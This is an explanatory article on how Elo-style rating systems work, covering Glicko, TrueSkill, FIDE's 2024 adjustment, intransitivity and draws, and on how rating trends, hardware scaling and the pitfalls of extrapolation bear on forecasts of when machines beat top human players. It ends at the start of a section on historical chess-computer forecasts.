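# Forecasting when AI will beat top human players from rating trends

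## How rating systems measure playing strength

A playing-strength rating is a number calculated from a competitor's results against other competitors. Chess federations, online gaming services and AI researchers publish ratings, and most use a descendant of the system Arpad Elo devised for American chess around 1960. The World Chess Federation, FIDE, adopted it about a decade later, and Elo (1978) set out the full theory in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*.

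Chess computers that entered human tournaments were rated like human players. From the 1980s on, people plotted those ratings by year, drew a line through the points and extended it to the world champion's rating to estimate when a machine would become the best player in the world. Forecasters have since used the same method for other games. The method assumes that a 100-point difference means the same at every rating level, in every decade, and for machines as well as people. How far that is true depends on how the ratings are calculated.

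### The Elo formula

The computer scientist Regan writes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that the system rests on a single axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points. A win counts 1 point, a draw ½ and a loss 0, and the share that the difference predicts is called the expected score. The expected score is not quite a probability of winning, since a player who wins half the games and draws the other half has the same expected score, 0.75, as one who wins three quarters and loses the rest. For this reason, a teacher at the University at Buffalo prefers the term "points expectation".

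The curve that turns rating differences into expected scores follows from an older model of paired comparisons, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give each player a positive strength γ. In the Bradley–Terry model, player A beats player B with probability γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B), so a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. Only the ratio of the strengths counts. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so write γ = 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, and divide top and bottom by A's term:

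E = 10^(R_A/400) / (10^(R_A/400) + 10^(R_B/400)) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), with D = R_A − R_B.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) derives the same formula using natural logarithms and a change of base. The number 400 is a choice of units that makes a 400-point lead equal to odds of 10 to 1, which also sets the odds for every other lead. The last column below comes from the rating regulations of FIDE (2023).

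| Rating lead D | Odds, 10^(D/400) | Expected score E | FIDE's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The small disagreement in the bottom row arises because FIDE's figures and the formula above use different curves. Elo first assumed that a player's form varies from day to day along a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and FIDE's figures still fit that curve. The US federation later switched to the logistic curve used in the formula. The two curves are nearly the same over the range that matters for most games.

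Adding rating differences multiplies the odds. If A has 3 to 1 odds of beating B, and B has the same odds of beating C, each is rated 191 points above the next. The formula then implies that A has 9 to 1 odds of beating C, a lead of 382 points, whether or not A and C have ever played. This is a strong empirical claim, and it does not always hold.

Ratings change after each game by the rule R′ = R + K(S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a factor that the federation chooses. If a player rated 1800 meets one rated 2000, with K = 20 for both, the weaker player's expected score is 0.24. A win therefore adds 20 × (1 − 0.24) = 15.2 points to that player's rating, a draw adds 5.2 and a loss subtracts 4.8, while the opponent's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If the weaker player wins 24 games in a hundred and loses the rest, the gains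 (24 × 15.2) and the losses (76 × 4.8) both come to 364.8 points and the rating stays where it is. A rating that starts too low rises until the gains and losses balance.

A large K makes a rating respond faster to recent results but also makes it noisier. FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers until they have played 30 games and for juniors below 2300, 20 for most other players, and 10 for anyone who has ever reached 2400. When two opponents have different values of K, the total number of points in the pool can change. A junior with K = 40 who beats the 2000-rated player above gains 30.4 points, while the loser loses only 15.2.

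A machine that has played only one event is usually given a performance rating, which is the rating at which its score would have been the expected one. By FIDE's table, scoring 7.5 out of 10 against opponents who average 2000 gives a performance rating of 2193. With one win fewer, it would be 2110. A perfect score has no finite performance rating, so FIDE enters a notional 800 points above the opposition. These problems affect the whole history of machine ratings because the data are so sparse. Regan estimates that all notable matches between humans and computers under standard tournament conditions over forty years total in the low hundreds of games, with at most a dozen for any major version of a machine.

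### Uncertainty and teams

An Elo rating doesn't show whether it is based on 12 games or 1,200. Mark Glickman, a Harvard statistician, calls this the system's fundamental weakness in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition*. His Glicko system, from the 1990s, keeps Elo's logistic curve and gives each player a second number, the rating deviation. In an example that the chess site Lichess reproduces, a rating of 1850 with a deviation of 50 means 95% confidence that the player's true strength is between 1750 and 1950.

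The deviation shrinks as a player completes games and grows during inactivity. *Glicko Boost* gives the original rule for this growth, in which the deviation after each period becomes √(RD² + c²), up to a cap of 350, where RD is the old deviation and c is a constant. If c is 15, a player with a deviation of 50 who sits out ten periods returns with a deviation of about 69. A larger deviation also makes a player's rating change more after a surprising result, and a win counts for less when the opponent's rating is uncertain.

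TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for its Xbox Live gaming service, also had to rate individual players in video games where teams compete. In *TrueSkill*, Herbrich, Minka and Graepel describe each player's skill by a mean and a standard deviation, which start at 25 and 25/3. In the model, a player's performance varies from game to game around their skill, and a team's performance is the sum of its members' performances. The team with the higher sum wins, unless the difference falls within a set margin, in which case the game is a draw. The system estimates each member's skill from the order in which the teams finish.

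The leaderboards showed the mean minus three standard deviations, so a newcomer began at 0 and nobody could reach the top on a few lucky games. A graph of these ratings can therefore rise without any improvement in play. If a player's estimated mean stays at 25 while the standard deviation falls from 8.3 to 2, the displayed rating climbs from 0 to 19.

### Why only differences count

Adding 500 points to every rating on a list changes none of the predictions, because the formula uses only the rating difference, D. The zero point is a convention. FIDE's regulations call the scale "arbitrary", and the US federation decided that an average club player should have 1500, as ChessBase India's *The origin and accuracy of Elo rating* recounts. AI researchers who rank models by paired comparisons also choose their own reference points. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) centres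 its scale on 1500. *ArtifactArena* (2026), in which AI models compete through the artifacts they build, sets the mean at 1000, and *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) fixes one contestant at zero. A model rated 1100 on one list may therefore be weaker than a model rated 200 on another.

Ratings from two groups that never play each other can't be compared directly. Suppose A scores 76% against B in one club, and C scores 76% against D in another. A is rated 200 points above B, and C 200 above D, but we can't tell from these results whether A is stronger than C, because any offset between the two clubs' ratings fits the data equally well. To compare the clubs, we need games between them, common opponents, or an anchor, which is a player with a fixed rating who plays in both.

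The accuracy of a comparison between machine and human ratings then depends on the games that link the two pools. Ten games between two equal players who never draw give a standard error of about 110 rating points, and a hundred games give about 35. If ten such games are the only link, every machine's rating relative to the humans shares that 110-point error, however many thousand games the machines have played among themselves. Regan notes that games between computers do not connect to the human scale at all, so lists that rate chess engines against one another need separate evidence before their ratings can be compared with a grandmaster's.

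Conversions between rating pools also go out of date. Brian Valentine, the English Chess Federation's ratings manager, said in a note shared in a forum thread (de Coverly, 2024) that the federation's ratings used to have a fairly clear linear relation to FIDE's. That relation stopped holding in March 2024, when FIDE changed its scale and the English federation did not.

Even within one well-connected pool, progress that is steady in Elo can speed up or slow down by other measures. A gain of 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, observes that as a chess program's speed keeps doubling, its rating rises linearly while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially.

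### Inflation, deflation and FIDE's 2024 adjustment

The strength that a given rating represents can also change over time. It falls under inflation and rises under deflation. Some changes to the scale result from official decisions. According to ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*, FIDE gave 100 free points to almost all women in 1987, and from 1993 it gradually lowered the minimum rating for entering the list, once 2205 for men, to 1000. The average rating on the list fell steeply as weaker players joined, though no one had become worse at chess, so the average is a poor reference point for measuring strength.

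Other shifts in ratings build up through ordinary games. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, the statistician Sonas (2024) compared five years of FIDE-rated games with the federation's own table of expected scores. Players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the expected 76%. The table lists 68% as the expected score for a 133-point lead. Players rated near 1000 scored 19% against opponents rated 1400, instead of the expected 8%. Players rated 1000 and 2000 performed less than 600 points apart against the same level of opposition. Sonas concluded that the ratings were "too spread out" and that the problem had worsened over more than a decade.

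Sonas traced most of the rating deflation to newcomers. Between 2010 and 2013, 46% of first ratings fell between 1600 and 1899, and those that were too low roughly balanced those that were too high. In later years the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and players who started there gained points immediately, which shows that they had been underrated from the start. Those points came from established players. In an example from Lichess, an adult rated 1900 draws with a junior who is just as strong but rated 400 points lower. The adult's expected score is 92% but the actual score is 50%, so with K = 20 the adult loses 20 × 0.42 = 8.4 points despite playing at their usual level. The adult is now slightly underrated and takes some points from the next opponent, which spreads the loss to higher-rated players. Sonas pointed out that the number of players rated 2200 or above had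 stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January since 2010, while the number of lower-rated players grew enormously.

FIDE adopted most of his proposals on 1 March 2024. Every player rated between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase of 0.40 × (2000 − rating), according to *FIDE Set To Make Significant Changes To Rating System In January* (2023). A rating of 1000 became 1400, 1600 became 1760 and 2000 did not change. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* reports that about 350,000 players gained points and close to 70,000 did not. The minimum rating rose from 1000 to 1400. First ratings now include two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. With these draws, a newcomer who scores 2 out of 5 against opponents averaging 1500 starts at about 1536, instead of 1428 without them.

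On a graph, the adjustment appears as an overnight jump of 160 points for a player rated 1600, even though the player's strength has not changed. The adjustment also did not fully correct the ratings. Sonas's simulations had suggested that it would remove about two thirds of the gap between expected and actual scores. In *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, the blogger vladchess (2025) found that ratings above 2000 were still deflating fifteen months later.

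Ratings at the top of the list, which a forecast about machines and champions needs, received no direct correction. Elite players mostly play each other, which protects them from deflation for a while, but Sonas thought it had reached the 2600s by 2023. Rules can also inflate ratings. FIDE treats a lead of more than 400 points as if it were 400, so the favourite's expected score never exceeds 92% and each win is worth at least 0.08 × K. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points in September 2025 from 11 wins against opponents rated as low as 1800 (with K = 10, 11 × 0.08 × 10 = 8.8). Within weeks, FIDE abolished the cap for players rated 2650 and above.

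One way to avoid a drifting scale is to rate moves instead of results. Regan used a strong chess program to judge the moves in thousands of games by players of known rating, then fitted a model to their errors. The model assigns an "Intrinsic Performance Rating" to any set of moves, human or machine, from any year. The error bars for a single match are often 200 points or more in either direction, so this method can check a trend only roughly.

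### How well ratings predict results

Sonas found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68%, less than the formula predicts, though games among masters came closer to expectation. One reason is that some juniors are underrated. Another would apply even in a stable pool, because ratings are estimates. When two players appear 200 points apart, the higher-rated one is more likely to have been lucky and the lower-rated one unlucky, so the true gap tends to be smaller. Regan mentions this effect and still considers Elo "reasonably reliable for projections". *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* points out that the formula also leaves out the advantage of the first move.

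More elaborate rating systems improve predictions of who will win less than one might expect. Herbrich and colleagues ran Elo and TrueSkill on thousands of games from the test phase of the shooter Halo 2. In one-on-one games, Elo put the players in the wrong order 33.2% of the time and TrueSkill 32.4%, while in four-against-four games Elo was marginally better. These error rates are high partly because the service tried to match equal players, which made results harder to predict. TrueSkill's advantage was larger in close one-on-one games. When each system was tested on the fifth of these games that were most evenly matched according to the other system's ratings, Elo was wrong in 40.6% and TrueSkill in 30.8%.

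*New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) distinguishes two uses of the Elo formula, ranking players and estimating the odds. In simulated matches with wins, draws and losses, Elo ratings were about as useful as those from a method that models draws explicitly, provided that a separately fitted formula converted them into probabilities. The standard formula gave the worst predictions of all those compared, with a penalty score (lower is better) of 1.12 or 1.16 depending on K, against 0.98 to 1.00 for the method that models draws. For forecasters, the order of players on a rating list therefore deserves more trust than the percentages people derive from it.

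### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Recalibration cannot fix every error, because a single rating per player cannot represent cyclic results, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If each of those win rates is 75% and all three players meet equally often, they end up with equal ratings, and the formula wrongly predicts 50% for every pairing.

Changing only the schedule can also change the ratings. If A and C never meet, A settles 191 points above B, and B settles 191 above C. The formula then gives A an expected score of 90% against C, although A would lose three out of four games to C. If A and B never meet instead, B is rated highest, C second and A lowest. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that Elo has exactly one set of final ratings for any fixed schedule that connects all the players,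 but that whenever the true strengths are not perfectly additive, some schedules lead to different ratings.

Elo can predict the wrong odds even when the players have a clear order. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, Elo predicts that A will beat C at 9 to 1, but the true odds might be only 4 to 1. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, argue that real games are typically like this, with a clear order among players but differences in strength that don't add up as Elo assumes. They proved that Elo fails on some very simple games of this kind, and their alternative system predicted results from real games significantly better.

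Ratings of chess programs can be far off in predicting head-to-head results. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces a family of chess-playing neural networks and rates each by its score against one anchor, the engine Stockfish with its strength reduced to 2000. One network was rated 1890, below two rival models at 2001 and 2021. Those gaps imply scores of about 35% and 32% against them, but it won the matches with 57.5% and 56.1%. Stockfish at that setting mixes strong moves with deliberate mistakes, and skill at exploiting such an opponent evidently differs from general skill at chess. Fitting ratings to all 64,746 games at once gave a fairer ranking but left some of the inconsistency. Machine ratings based on a single anchor call for particular caution, as does inferring that a machine rated above the champion would beat the champion.

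### Draws near perfect play

In chess, stronger players draw more often. The extreme case is correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and are usually allowed to consult engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between top correspondence players end in a draw. In 149,731 games between players rated exactly 50 points apart, the odds of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating and levelled off only near the top.

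Elo counts a draw as half a win and half a loss. Suppose one player draws 95% of the games against a rival and wins the rest. The expected score is 0.95 × ½ + 0.05 = 0.525, which the formula converts to a lead of only 17 points. If the draws were left out, the player would have a perfect score, and the formula would set no upper limit on the lead. Frequent draws made the ratings of the best correspondence players stagnate and bunch together. In 2023 their federation replaced its Elo system with one designed by Glickman, in which the chance of a draw depends on the strength of both players.

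Regan uses this point to argue that chess ratings have a ceiling. Suppose that today's best engine can draw a share d of its games against any opponent, even a perfect one. It then scores at least d/2, so games against it can't give an opponent a rating more than a fixed number of points above its own. That limit is 191 points if d is one half and 35 if d is nine tenths. A curve of machine ratings that flattens near the top of chess may therefore reflect draws as much as any slowdown in the programs' improvement. Regan expected more room for ratings to rise in Go, where each side plays over a hundred moves and a very small margin separates a win from a loss.

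## How a rating trend becomes a forecast date

To turn ratings into a date, a forecaster chooses an event to predict, puts humans and machines on one scale, and fits a line to the machine ratings. The forecaster then subtracts the humans' yearly improvement from the line's slope to get the speed at which the gap is closing, and divides the gap by that speed to get the number of years until the event. Most of the error comes from deciding what counts as winning and which data to fit.

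### Choosing a milestone

A milestone is the event whose date the forecast gives. For a board game, it is usually a win against the world champion in a single game, a win against the champion in a match, or a machine rating above the highest human rating. A program can reach these milestones years apart. The single-game win tends to come first, because a weaker player can sometimes beat a stronger one in a single game. The date of a match win depends partly on when someone organises a match and on its rules, such as the number of games, the time per move, and whether the human may study the program's earlier games. The rating milestone doesn't depend on a single event, but nobody can observe exactly when it happens, because machines seldom play enough humans to get an exact rating.

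Beating the champion nearly every time is a more demanding milestone. A 91% score requires a rating lead of 400 points. If machines gain on humans by 35 points a year, they reach that lead more than eleven years after the ratings cross.

The forecast's wording also has to specify the hardware. Regan estimated in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) that the best chess programs lose perhaps 100 to 250 rating points on a laptop or smartphone. At 35 points a year, programs would take three to seven years to make up that loss, so the date when a phone beats the champion needs a separate forecast from the date when any computer does.

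### Computing the crossing date

Take an invented example. The best program has a rating of 2500 and the best human 2800, both on a scale that rests on games between humans and machines. Past ratings suggest that machines gain about 40 points a year, though 30 or 50 would also fit, and that the top humans gain 5. The net slope is the machine gain minus the human gain, and the crossing date is the date on which the two ratings are equal:

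years to crossing = (top human rating − top machine rating) / (machine gain − human gain)

| Machine gain per year | Net slope | Years to crossing | Years if humans stood still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| 40 | 35 | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| 50 | 45 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

The forecast is about 7 to 12 years, with a central estimate of 8.6. The range is lopsided because the slope is in the denominator. If machines gained ten fewer points a year, the forecast would be 3.4 years longer, while ten more points a year would shorten it by 1.9 years. If machines gained 15 points a year, they would catch up in 30 years, and at 5 points or fewer they never would.

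Human improvement can therefore matter a great deal. *Chess*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, quotes an analyst who thought that the top humans were "improving just as fast" as the top computers. If so, the trends never cross and there is no date to compute. The human trend also depends partly on the machines. The research group AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that the highest human rating on record, 2882, is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, because top players learn from them.

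The range for the machine slope should come from the data. If ten yearly ratings scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 100 points, the fitted slope has a standard error of about 11 points a year, which would justify a range such as 30 to 50. Twenty years of equally noisy ratings would cut the error to about 4, but a longer record may mix periods of faster and slower progress. Even for computer chess, the best-documented case, the slope varies with the data. Grace puts it at around 50 points a year over four decades and cites a 1994 estimate of roughly 40. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives 37.6 for 1957 to 2019.

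The size of the gap is also uncertain. If only ten games connect the machines to the human scale, the gap's standard error is at least 110 points. The true gap in the example could easily be 190 or 410 points instead of 300, which would move the central estimate to 5.4 or 11.7 years. Combined with the error in the slope, this gives the 8.6-year forecast a standard error of at least four years, with more of the risk on the late side. These estimates all assume that the trend stays linear.

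### Winning a match before the ratings cross

A player 100 points behind has an expected score of 0.36. If no games end in draws, this is also the chance of winning each game, and the chance of winning at least four games out of six is

15 × 0.36⁴ × 0.64² + 6 × 0.36⁵ × 0.64 + 0.36⁶ ≈ 0.13.

The three terms cover exactly four, five and six wins. In the example, the program is 100 points behind after 5.7 years, almost three years before the crossing date. The table shows the program's progress along the central line.

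| Points behind | Years from now | Chance of winning a given game | At least one win in six games | At least four wins in six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 15% | 63% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 2.9 | 24% | 81% | 3% |
| 100 | 5.7 | 36% | 93% | 13% |
| 0 | 8.6 | 50% | 98% | 34% |

In a six-game match against the champion today, the program would probably win at least one game but would have almost no chance of winning the match. Draws make an upset less likely. If half the games end in draws and the expected score stays at 0.36, a program 100 points behind wins each game only 11% of the time, and its chance of winning the match falls from 13% without draws to about 9%.

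An underdog that plays more matches is more likely to win at least one. A program rated 100 points behind has about a 50% chance of winning at least one of five matches. If the program in the example plays one six-game match at the end of every year, its chance of having won at least one is 46% after seven years and 62% after eight, so its first match win will more likely than not come before the crossing date of 8.6 years. With three matches a year, the chance reaches about 50% after five years. These figures treat the matches as independent, which somewhat overstates the program's chances, since a champion can learn from each match.

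A forecaster who predicts when the ratings will cross and then checks that date against the first famous victory may therefore conclude that machines surpassed humans earlier than predicted, even when the trend line was exactly right. The victory may also come long after the ratings cross if champions decline to play or nobody pays for a match.

### Why ratings rise in straight lines

Computer speed multiplied over the years instead of rising by a fixed amount, so a steady rise in rating needs an explanation. Most of the explanation is how chess programs use that speed. A classical program looks ahead through possible moves and replies. If each side has ten moves to consider, looking four plies ahead (a ply is one move by one player) means examining 10,000 positions, and six plies means a million. Real programs skip many of these. Grace reports an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn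 that a sixfold increase in speed lets a program search one ply deeper.

If each extra ply adds about the same number of points, so does each doubling of speed, and

yearly rating gain = points per doubling × doublings per year.

When computing power doubles at regular intervals, the rating then rises by the same amount every year.

Ken Thompson, the Bell Labs engineer who built the chess machine Belle, tested the first step of this argument in the early 1980s by having Belle play a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) reports that he ran matches of 20 games at depths from three to eight plies, and the deeper copy was 246 points stronger on average. In a second experiment, copies searching at each depth from four to nine plies all played one another, and the gain was 217 points per ply. Grace puts the gain at around 200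 points per ply between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and lower above 2000. If each extra ply takes six times the computing, 200 points per ply is about 77 points per doubling of computing.

Researchers expected the gain to shrink eventually, but this was difficult to show. Heinz points out that Thompson's matches, and later ones with other programs, were far too short. If the deeper copy scores 80% over 20 games, the standard error is nearly 100 rating points, half the size of the effect. Heinz therefore had Fritz 6 play 14,650 games against itself at depths from 5 to 12 plies. The sixth ply added 159 points and the seventh 169. The gain then fell at every step, to 84 points for the twelfth. The deeper copy's losses stayed near 11%, but its wins fell from 56% to 36% while draws rose from 31% to 52%. Much of the decline in the gain therefore came from better play turning more games into draws.

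Games between copies of one program also exaggerate the value of computing power. In *PACHI* (2012), Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly measured this with their Go program Pachi, which uses Monte Carlo tree search, choosing moves by playing out thousands of semi-random games from the current position. A second processor core gained Pachi 380 points against a copy of itself but only 150 against a different program, Fuego. A copy has the same weaknesses, so a slightly deeper search can exploit them repeatedly. Belle's 200 points per ply may be too high for the same reason.

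The two authors raised Pachi's simulated games per move from about 16,000 to 8 million, or nine doublings, in matches against Fuego. Each doubling added about 100 points in the middle of that range and about 50 at the top, with no sign of a plateau. Grace found a similar pattern in a 2008 test of two other Go programs, the strong MoGo and the much weaker FatMan. Each doubling added about 100 points, and the gains gradually shrank. A forum post, *The scaling of Deep Learning MCTS Go engines*, gives figures for the program Crazy Stone in dan, the grades of advanced Go players. Doubling its thinking time gained 0.87 of a grade at 3 dan and 0.63 at 6 dan.

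Chess engines at the top of the rating lists also gained fewer points from each doubling of speed as they improved. Regan wrote in 2014 that people had put the gain at 50 points ten years earlier and now put it closer to 30. He also wrote that doubling the number of processor cores brought only 60 to 65% of the benefit of doubling the speed. A forecaster who takes the points per doubling from weak programs and applies them near the top of the scale will therefore predict a date that is too early.

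### Learning from self-play

Newer programs spend most of their computing power before the game starts. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, trains a neural network by playing against itself. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied how far training computation determines playing strength in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 versions during training, and had each pair of versions for the same board size play 1,024 games. The ratings are relative to a program that plays these small boards perfectly, whose rating is fixed at zero.

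The best rating for a given amount of training computation followed the same curve on every board. With very little computation, networks played no better than random and the curve was flat. It then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in computation and levelled off at perfect play. The straight, rising part came from a series of networks. Each improved for a while and then reached a plateau, after which a larger network had the best rating. Long straight lines in the history of computer chess may have a similar origin, with new designs replacing ones that had stopped improving.

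Jones could also predict the curves for large boards from those for small ones. Perfect play required about seven times as much computation with each step up in board size. If the same were true of other games, results on an easy version of a game would help predict when AI will succeed at a hard version.

At 500 points per tenfold increase in computation, doubling a player's computation adds about 150 points. Jones says that a player with twice the computation wins about two thirds of the time (the formula gives 70%), and compares this to a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with strength γ equal to computation, and it implies 400 points per tenfold increase.

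A more general version assumes that strength grows as a power of computation, γ ∝ C^α, where C is the computation and α is a constant that depends on the game and the type of program. Each tenfold increase in computation then adds 400 × α rating points. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024) uses this form for AlphaZero-type programs in several games, and Jones's result for Hex corresponds to α = 1.25.

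A trend in computing power is a guide to ratings only as long as programs can use the extra power. In Neumann and Gros's experiments with checkers and the African game Oware, larger networks were stronger up to a certain size and weaker beyond it. In both games many lines of play lead to the same few endings, so late-game positions turn up unusually often in training. The researchers found evidence that the larger networks learned these positions better at the expense of early positions that mattered more. The networks had not reached the limit of perfect play, at least in Oware, where networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

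### How much of the trend is hardware

Thompson and colleagues looked for the same relation in data they collected on the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and 104 Go programs from 1990 on. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had used a similar figure to plan its hardware, 200 points per tenfold increase in speed.

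The computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, that growth would produce 34 of the 37.6 points that the programs gained each year. In the paper's fit, differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go.

Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so a fit with computing power as its only input includes much of the gain from better software in hardware's effect. The 88% is therefore not the share of progress due to hardware. The causal claim rests on experiments in which engineers gave a system more computing power and saw it improve. Those experiments show that hardware helped, but not how much software contributed.

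Running programs on hardware from another period better separates the effects of hardware and software. In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated chess programs since the 1980s, moved its tests to machines with twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system. According to Grace, the average program gained 120 points. Modern programs have also been tested on old hardware. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that Stockfish, a leading free engine, reaches Kasparov's 1997 level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, puts Stockfish 8 at about 3400 under tournament conditions and at about 3000 with the computing power of a 1997 home computer. Better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress.

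Grace estimates that hardware accounts for about half of the progress in chess, though she calls the estimate very noisy. The split between hardware and software matters for a simple extrapolation only if one of them starts to improve faster or slower, because only its share of the slope then changes.

The next table converts the results to points per doubling.

| Programs | What doubled | Opponents | Points per doubling | Source |
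|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle (chess) | speed, at six times per ply | itself | 84–95 | Heinz |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | computing power | humans, later programs | 73 | Thompson and colleagues |
| Top chess engines | speed | not stated | 50, later about 30 | *The New Chess World Champion* |
| Pachi (Go) | simulated games per move | Fuego | 100, falling to 50 | Baudiš and Gailly |
| Go programs since 1990 | computing power | humans | 74 | Thompson and colleagues |
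| AlphaZero-type networks (Hex) | training computation | one another | 150 | Jones |

The near-identical figures for the history of chess and Go are probably a coincidence, because the points in the two rows are different units. Thompson and colleagues inferred the Go ratings from ranks and handicaps and converted them with the European Go Federation's scale, on which one dan is always 100 points. In ordinary Elo points, the value of a dan varies with rank, as the forum post on Crazy Stone illustrates.

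### Is a linear gain in Elo "really" exponential?

In January 2018 the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten used the linear trend in chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines at a runaway pace. He pointed out on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that exponential growth in computing capacity and algorithm performance had produced only linear growth in chess ratings over more than 30 years. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, there will be no explosion. Thorstad (2024) makes a related case at length in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, arguing that predictions of runaway machine intelligence rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

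Some readers objected that a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in quality. In the follow-up, CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten agreed that one can exponentiate Elo to define a second rating, which he called ExpElo. ExpElo is the strength γ of the Bradley–Terry model, so it makes the same predictions as Elo, but a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. Felten still considered Elo the natural measure for chess, because officials had adopted it long before this debate and the US federation's skill classes are all 200 Elo points wide. That is weak support, since classes defined in Elo points will be evenly spaced in Elo.

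One commenter, Sami Liedes, replied that we can only rank players from worse to better, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably right for chess. Liedes's claim is slightly too strong, because we can also learn from results how often one player beats another. But we can't learn from them whether going from 1000 to 1200 is as large an improvement in chess skill as going from 2600 to 2800, and Felten's argument about machine design depends on the answer.

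The machine passes the human on the same day on the Elo and ExpElo scales, because exponentiating both ratings leaves their order unchanged. But the forecast date depends on which scale the forecaster uses to draw a straight line. In the example, the program starts with 0.178 times the champion's strength, and a net slope of 35 Elo points a year multiplies that ratio by 1.22 annually. The ratio rose by 0.032 during the past year. A straight line on the ExpElo scale adds another 0.032 every year and puts the crossing 25 years away, compared with 8.6 years for a straight line in Elo. The Elo line is preferable because past ratings have followed it, and growth in computing power explains why.

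Felten added that the growth would soon end on either scale, because the best programs were approaching perfect play and their ratings had a ceiling, as in Regan's argument about draws. This ceiling can distort forecasts of when a machine will pass the best humans, unless those humans are well below it.

### What breaks a line

A new method can push ratings well above the trend. *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) plots the highest ratings on a server where Go programs play one another. After Monte Carlo methods arrived in 2006, ratings rose slowly until 2012. When deep learning came in 2016, ratings made a big jump on the full 19×19 board, though further improvement looked very hard on the small 9×9 board. Such a jump is easiest to judge in years of earlier progress. If programs had been gaining 40 points a year, a jump of 200 points equals five years of progress.

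Money can have the same effect without any new idea. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 242 points, a company that suddenly gives a chess program 100 times as much computing power raises its rating by 484 points, or almost 13 years of progress at the historical rate. DeepMind made a similar jump in Go with the hardware it used for AlphaGo. Progress can also slow. If computing power doubles every three years instead of every two, the part of the slope that comes from hardware falls by a third. Thompson and colleagues warn that as chips improve more slowly, further gains in performance will require exponentially growing budgets.

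Effort is harder to measure than hardware, and Grace notes that we rarely know how many people worked on a program or for how many hours. She suggests assuming that effort is roughly stable over a few years. This assumption works for a hobbyist community but fails when a large laboratory enters the field. It can also fail after a famous victory, when sponsors lose interest. Thompson and colleagues mention that the cost of the computers used for chess has fallen since 1997.

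Finally, the rating scale may change while the programs stay the same. At the start of 2012, the leading engines on the Chess Engine Grand Tournament list all dropped by around 200 points at once. No engine had become weaker, and Grace suspects that the rating method changed. Two causes can also coincide. In 2008, the Swedish list's top rating made a single large jump when the list moved to faster machines and a new engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace could separate the two effects because other lists, which had kept their old hardware, also rose sharply when Rybka 3 appeared, but by about 120 points less.

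## Forecasts of a computer chess champion, 1957 to 1997

People began forecasting when a computer would first become chess champion before any program could play a full game. The earliest forecasts relied on judgement alone because there were no machine ratings to extrapolate. Forecasts in the 1980s and early 1990s drew on rating trends, hardware plans and a survey of experts. People usually judge all these forecasts against Deep Blue's match win over Garry Kasparov in May 1997.

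### Judgements made without ratings

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, a fellow pioneer of AI, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In the long extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), Simon supports the forecast only by citing the general speed of research and mentioning that several computers knew "the rudiments of chess".

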